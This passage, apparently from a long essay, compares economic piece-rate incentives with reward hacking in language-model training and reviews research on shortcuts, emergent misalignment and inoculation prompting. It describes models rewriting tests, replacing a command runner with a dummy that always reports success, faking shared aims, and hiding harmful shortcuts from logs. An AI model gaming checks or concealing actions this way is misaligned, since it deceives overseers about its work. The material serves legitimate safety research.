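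All of these lead to roughly the same behaviour during training, so a record of rewards can't show which one applies. Similarly, a firm that sees only the number of boxes packed can't tell a packer who loves money from one who is saving up to open a rival business. *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models will come to want reward or anything like it. The theory mainly explains why good results in training don't show what a model wants.

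### Predictions that don't depend on the mechanism

Under choice, shaping or selection, quality will fall if the available ways of working that earn more tend to be worse. Under selection, the change in average quality exactly equals the covariance between quality and output, divided by average output. If each careful laboratory has a quality score of 1 and each hasty one a score of 0, the change here is −1/12, which is the fall from 50% to about 42%.

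The packer reaches a similar result by comparing ways she could spend her day. In policy-gradient training, the result also depends on how common each output already is, which is why the sound solution in the three-output example could lose ground to a shortcut that earned no more reward.

The mechanisms differ in what has to happen before behaviour changes:

| Situation | Choice | Shaping by reward | Selection |
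|---|---|---|---|
| Careless work earns more | Quality falls | Quality falls if careless work turns up in training | Quality falls if someone already works carelessly |
| Nobody has tried the shortcut | A worker can think of it | No reward can strengthen it directly | It can't spread until someone starts |
| The payer announces a new scheme | Behaviour can change at once | Nothing changes until new rewards arrive | Nothing changes until the mix does |
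| The payer inspects rarely | It works if workers expect a heavy enough penalty | It works through the attempts it catches | It works through those it removes |

The piece-rate evidence is safest to use for the first row. A developer who knows that careless attempts pass the tests more often than careful ones should expect careless work to increase, whatever goes on inside the model. Using the evidence for the last two rows is riskier. For example, a developer can learn little from the typing experiment about a policy that has no information about inspection.

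A current language model may belong in more than one column, because training shapes it, developers select it, and it can reason within a single attempt about who will check its work. Developers can find out how much that reasoning matters by changing what the model believes about its grader without changing its rewards. For o3, how much it mattered changed a good deal between early and late versions.

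## What remains after the pay or the reward stops

Choice and shaping also lead to different predictions about what happens once the payment ends. If the packer skimps on wrapping because of her piece rate, she should wrap properly again when the firm puts her back on an hourly wage. In the numerical example, her quality effort would rise from 8 back to 10. The multitask model doesn't include her pay history, so it predicts the same recovery after a day on piece rates as after ten years.

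A model keeps what it learned in training after the reward stops. In the three-output example, the policy takes the shortcut 88% of the time after 12 steps. If the developer then ends training and releases the model, the log-weights stop changing, so users who offer no reward still get the shortcut 88% of the time. We would expect this from Turner's account of reward as something that shapes habits during training. Undoing the habit takes more training. With the same step size and a perfect check that rewards only the sound solution, the sound solution becomes more likely than the shortcut after 15 further steps.

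### When the factory bonus ended

The Fujian factory experiment tests the first prediction, because half the workers had the bonus first and then lost it. Hong and colleagues report that these workers' defects did not differ significantly from the baseline once the bonus had ended. Their output also fell, from about 35% above the baseline to about 16% among those on a flat wage. Across both kinds of pay, workers who had just lost the bonus produced 8.2% more than at baseline, and workers who had not yet received it produced 9.1% more, so the bonus seems to have had no lasting effect on how fast people worked.

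The result for defects is imprecise. For all flat-wage workers in the round without a bonus, the estimated change from the baseline is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is nearly as large as the bonus's full effect. Only some of these workers had already lost the bonus, so the margin for them alone is presumably wider. Their quality may have recovered completely or only partly. The bonus also lasted just one day, which is hardly long enough to form a habit.

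Years of piece-rate pay might have a larger lasting effect. But the American shoe company wasted less after it gave up piece rates, so long-standing pieceworkers may be able to return to more careful work.

### A fine with lasting effects

Some payments do change behaviour even after they end. In *A Fine is a Price* (1998; final version 2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. They recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine for twelve weeks. While the fine was in place, more parents came late, and lateness stayed at its new level after the fine ended.

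Their explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into something they could buy. Parents may also have inferred from the modest fine that nothing worse would happen to them. Under either explanation, removing the fine doesn't restore what parents believed before. A piece rate could do similar damage if it convinced the packer that the firm doesn't care about wrapping, an effect the multitask model leaves out.

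The day-care result is a rather narrow basis for a general claim. The original study had only weekly averages for each centre, so it couldn't show whether the same parents kept coming late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the design with more detailed records in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, re-examined the finding with online surveys, which give researchers more control but are a poor test of whether real parents keep a habit. A fine also puts a price on the bad behaviour itself, whereas the packer's pay doesn't depend on wrapping.

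Still, a payment scheme can clearly affect people after it ends. In these cases, the lasting effect is mostly a belief about the other party, which the firm can try to correct by telling the packer that wrapping matters and then opening some boxes to check.

### Shortcuts carried into new tasks

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tracked a shortcut through several stages of training. Their models had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, and could edit both the file containing their answer and the file that tested it. A separate check, which had no effect on the reward, recorded whether the arithmetic was right.

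Researchers first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, all of which had passed the tests. About 1.2% had passed by cheating, for example by making the test always succeed. After this imitation stage, the models hardly ever cheated. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for passing the tests, and several began to cheat within 100 steps. One model with 7 billion parameters eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Only two of eight models learned to cheat without the imitation stage, and one model never learned to cheat even after going through it.

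The few bad examples also affected how models cheated. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test, as shown in some of the examples. A smaller model that learned to cheat without any examples changed the target number instead. Khalifa and colleagues found that the cheating carried over to ordinary programming exercises, where models copied expected answers from the tests they could see.

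How far such habits carry over depends on the model. EleutherAI trained models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others. After this training, Qwen models used the unfamiliar exploits more often only if they were asked to cheat, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used them more often even without being asked.

Another group of researchers tested whether learning minor shortcuts leads a model to take harmful ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 invented tasks. In many of these, the model could score highest by taking a shortcut that did only minor harm. They then tested it on new tasks where a shortcut would do serious harm and the model had to avoid detection. In one, a drone surveying a burnt warehouse earns a point for each hot spot it records, and can earn more by starting fires with its torch and deleting the evidence from its log. Successful cheating on such tasks rose from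 28% to 78%. When the training tasks had no monitoring, it still rose from 23% to 50%.

All these tasks had a similar format, and every prompt explained how the score would be calculated. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a habit can spread to more harmful shortcuts, but not that it persists when no score is given. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini changed less, and hardly at all when its training tasks had no monitoring.

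### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes the original case, in which models trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. This may happen because a model can fit the examples more easily by becoming generally bad than by learning one isolated bad habit. Soligo et al. (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the general change fitted the training data better and was more stable than the narrow one.

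*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, reported that shortcuts learned in reinforcement learning could have the same effect. The researchers first told models about the shortcuts, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to earlier training, and then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. One shortcut ended the program with a success signal before the tests could run. Another returned an object that tested as equal to anything. Models that learned to cheat also did worse on tests of quite different behaviour. For instance, they pretended to share their developer's aims and cooperated with malicious users.

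Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that the models learned the shortcuts fairly reliably but that wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 65% of runs on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but in no more than 5.5% on each of the other three tests. A comparison model with the same training but no working shortcuts also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so cheating may not explain the whole result. In two of the four models, training on the invented documents raised the overall misbehaviour score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found.

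Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found essentially no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks without telling them about any shortcuts, and the models learned many. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and even replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some new tasks, but often stopped after trying one idea. Their scores on Anthropic's six tests of misbehaviour stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test it had also failed before training.

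The same two models can become broadly misaligned, as they do when trained to imitate insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that Anthropic's invented documents may have led models to learn cheating as a single trait of a bad character, whereas their own models learned a collection of tricks. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have changed the result.

These experiments give good reason to expect a rewarded shortcut to appear in similar tasks, but much weaker reason to expect general misbehaviour, which the multitask model does not predict. If a packer leaves jars unwrapped to earn more, we have no particular reason to think she would also frame a colleague.

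### Giving permission for the shortcut

If learning shortcuts leads a model to misbehave in other ways because it associates them with bad character, a developer might limit the damage by presenting them as acceptable. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, or even asks for it. The rewarded outputs can stay the same, and the developer removes the instruction after training.

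*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with an example that involves no cheating. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then trained a second model on the same data, but began every example with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they tested this model without the instruction, it answered in English, though often still in capitals.

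Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. When a model learns by imitating an output, the push on that output's log-weight is proportional to 1 minus its probability. Suppose a model takes a shortcut 20% of the time by default and 90% of the time when an instruction asks for it. With the instruction, the push is one-eighth as strong, because 1 minus the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1. In support of this explanation, they first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

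Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to code in another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Every program in one of their training sets passed its single visible test by returning a fixed value. A model trained with prompts that asked for such programs cheated less on new problems than one trained on the same programs without the request. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems correctly than before training. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned from the bad examples how to follow instructions and write valid Python.

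The effect of the instruction depends on what it describes. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on examples of reward hacking with an instruction that described the model as malicious and evil. This greatly reduced unrelated misbehaviour, but the model still took the shortcuts when the instruction was absent. In Wichers and colleagues' experiment, the instructions that reduced cheating described the shortcut itself.

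In both papers, models learned to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce the shortcuts itself, and permission to use them may make it produce more. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, nearly every attempt during inoculated training used a shortcut, but almost none did after the researchers removed the instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's production training. Golechha and colleagues' results were unclear, and some of the highest rates of misbehaviour occurred in runs with inoculation.

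Yudelson and Ivanov tested whether banning cheating makes wider misbehaviour worse, as might be expected if permitting cheating reduces it. Partway through training, they told models that cheating was evil and that they must never do it. Cheating fell briefly and then returned, but no wider misbehaviour followed. The models never mentioned the ban in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it.

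Inoculation also has practical limits. The developer has to know about the shortcut beforehand to describe it, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made an instruction much less effective. Their early results suggest the protection may weaken with longer training. Two of six models also became more willing to misbehave on request.

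The misbehaviour can also return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When they used the instruction again with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if they had trained it on its own false answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Neither experiment used reinforcement learning, but the lower figure is probably the better guide to it, because reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs.

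Adding good examples has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python format like the training code's. In another experiment, they trained it on insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, which reduced the rate with the Python format to 0.41%. Later training can remove most of the misaligned behavior, even if standard tests don't detect the rest.

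A manager can also give permission. Suppose a shop needs its jars tonight, and the manager tells the packer that speed matters more than finish today. The packer leaves the jars unwrapped, but because she is following an instruction, she has no reason to conclude that wrapping never matters. She might well have concluded that if she had left them unwrapped on an ordinary day and been paid in full. Permission changes what she learns from the same work, as it does for an inoculated model.

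But the packer understands why the manager gave the permission and when it ends. If he tells her tomorrow never to leave a jar bare, she won't take it as a cue to leave one bare. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. On questions in the training format, some of these models later called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Training seems to have linked the words to the behaviour, so that they could trigger it even when their meaning was reversed.

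Permitting the shortcut also causes different problems for the manager and the developer. The manager's customers receive bare jars, some of which will break. The developer can tolerate bad patches because nobody has to use the ones a model writes during training, but a model that takes the shortcut on nearly every attempt gets little practice at the real task.

### Cheating and honest-looking mistakes

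Most of the evidence for wider misbehaviour after reinforcement learning involves obvious cheating. Anyone who reads the code can see that a model that makes the test program report success hasn't solved the problem. Zhang's false positives mostly looked like honest attempts with bugs that the tests missed. No reinforcement-learning experiment on wider misbehaviour has rewarded only mistakes of this kind, so we don't know whether rewarding them would also lead to wider misbehaviour.

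There is some reason to think they would spread less. Golechha and colleagues saw more misbehaviour in runs where the model reasoned openly about the shortcut than in runs where it wrote as if it were solving the problem honestly, but they compared only a few runs. Context matters in imitation training too. When the training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, the same code led to almost no misbehaviour in standard tests, although some returned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

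But training on harmless-looking examples can still cause wider misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues found some in a model trained only to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Insecure code can also look like an ordinary mistake to someone who doesn't know how the researchers chose it. Both experiments trained models to imitate a narrow set of examples, whereas a weak check usually rewards buggy programs alongside many sound ones.

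If a developer's tests mainly miss ordinary bugs, the more likely lasting problem is that the model will keep writing such bugs, as Zhang's models did.
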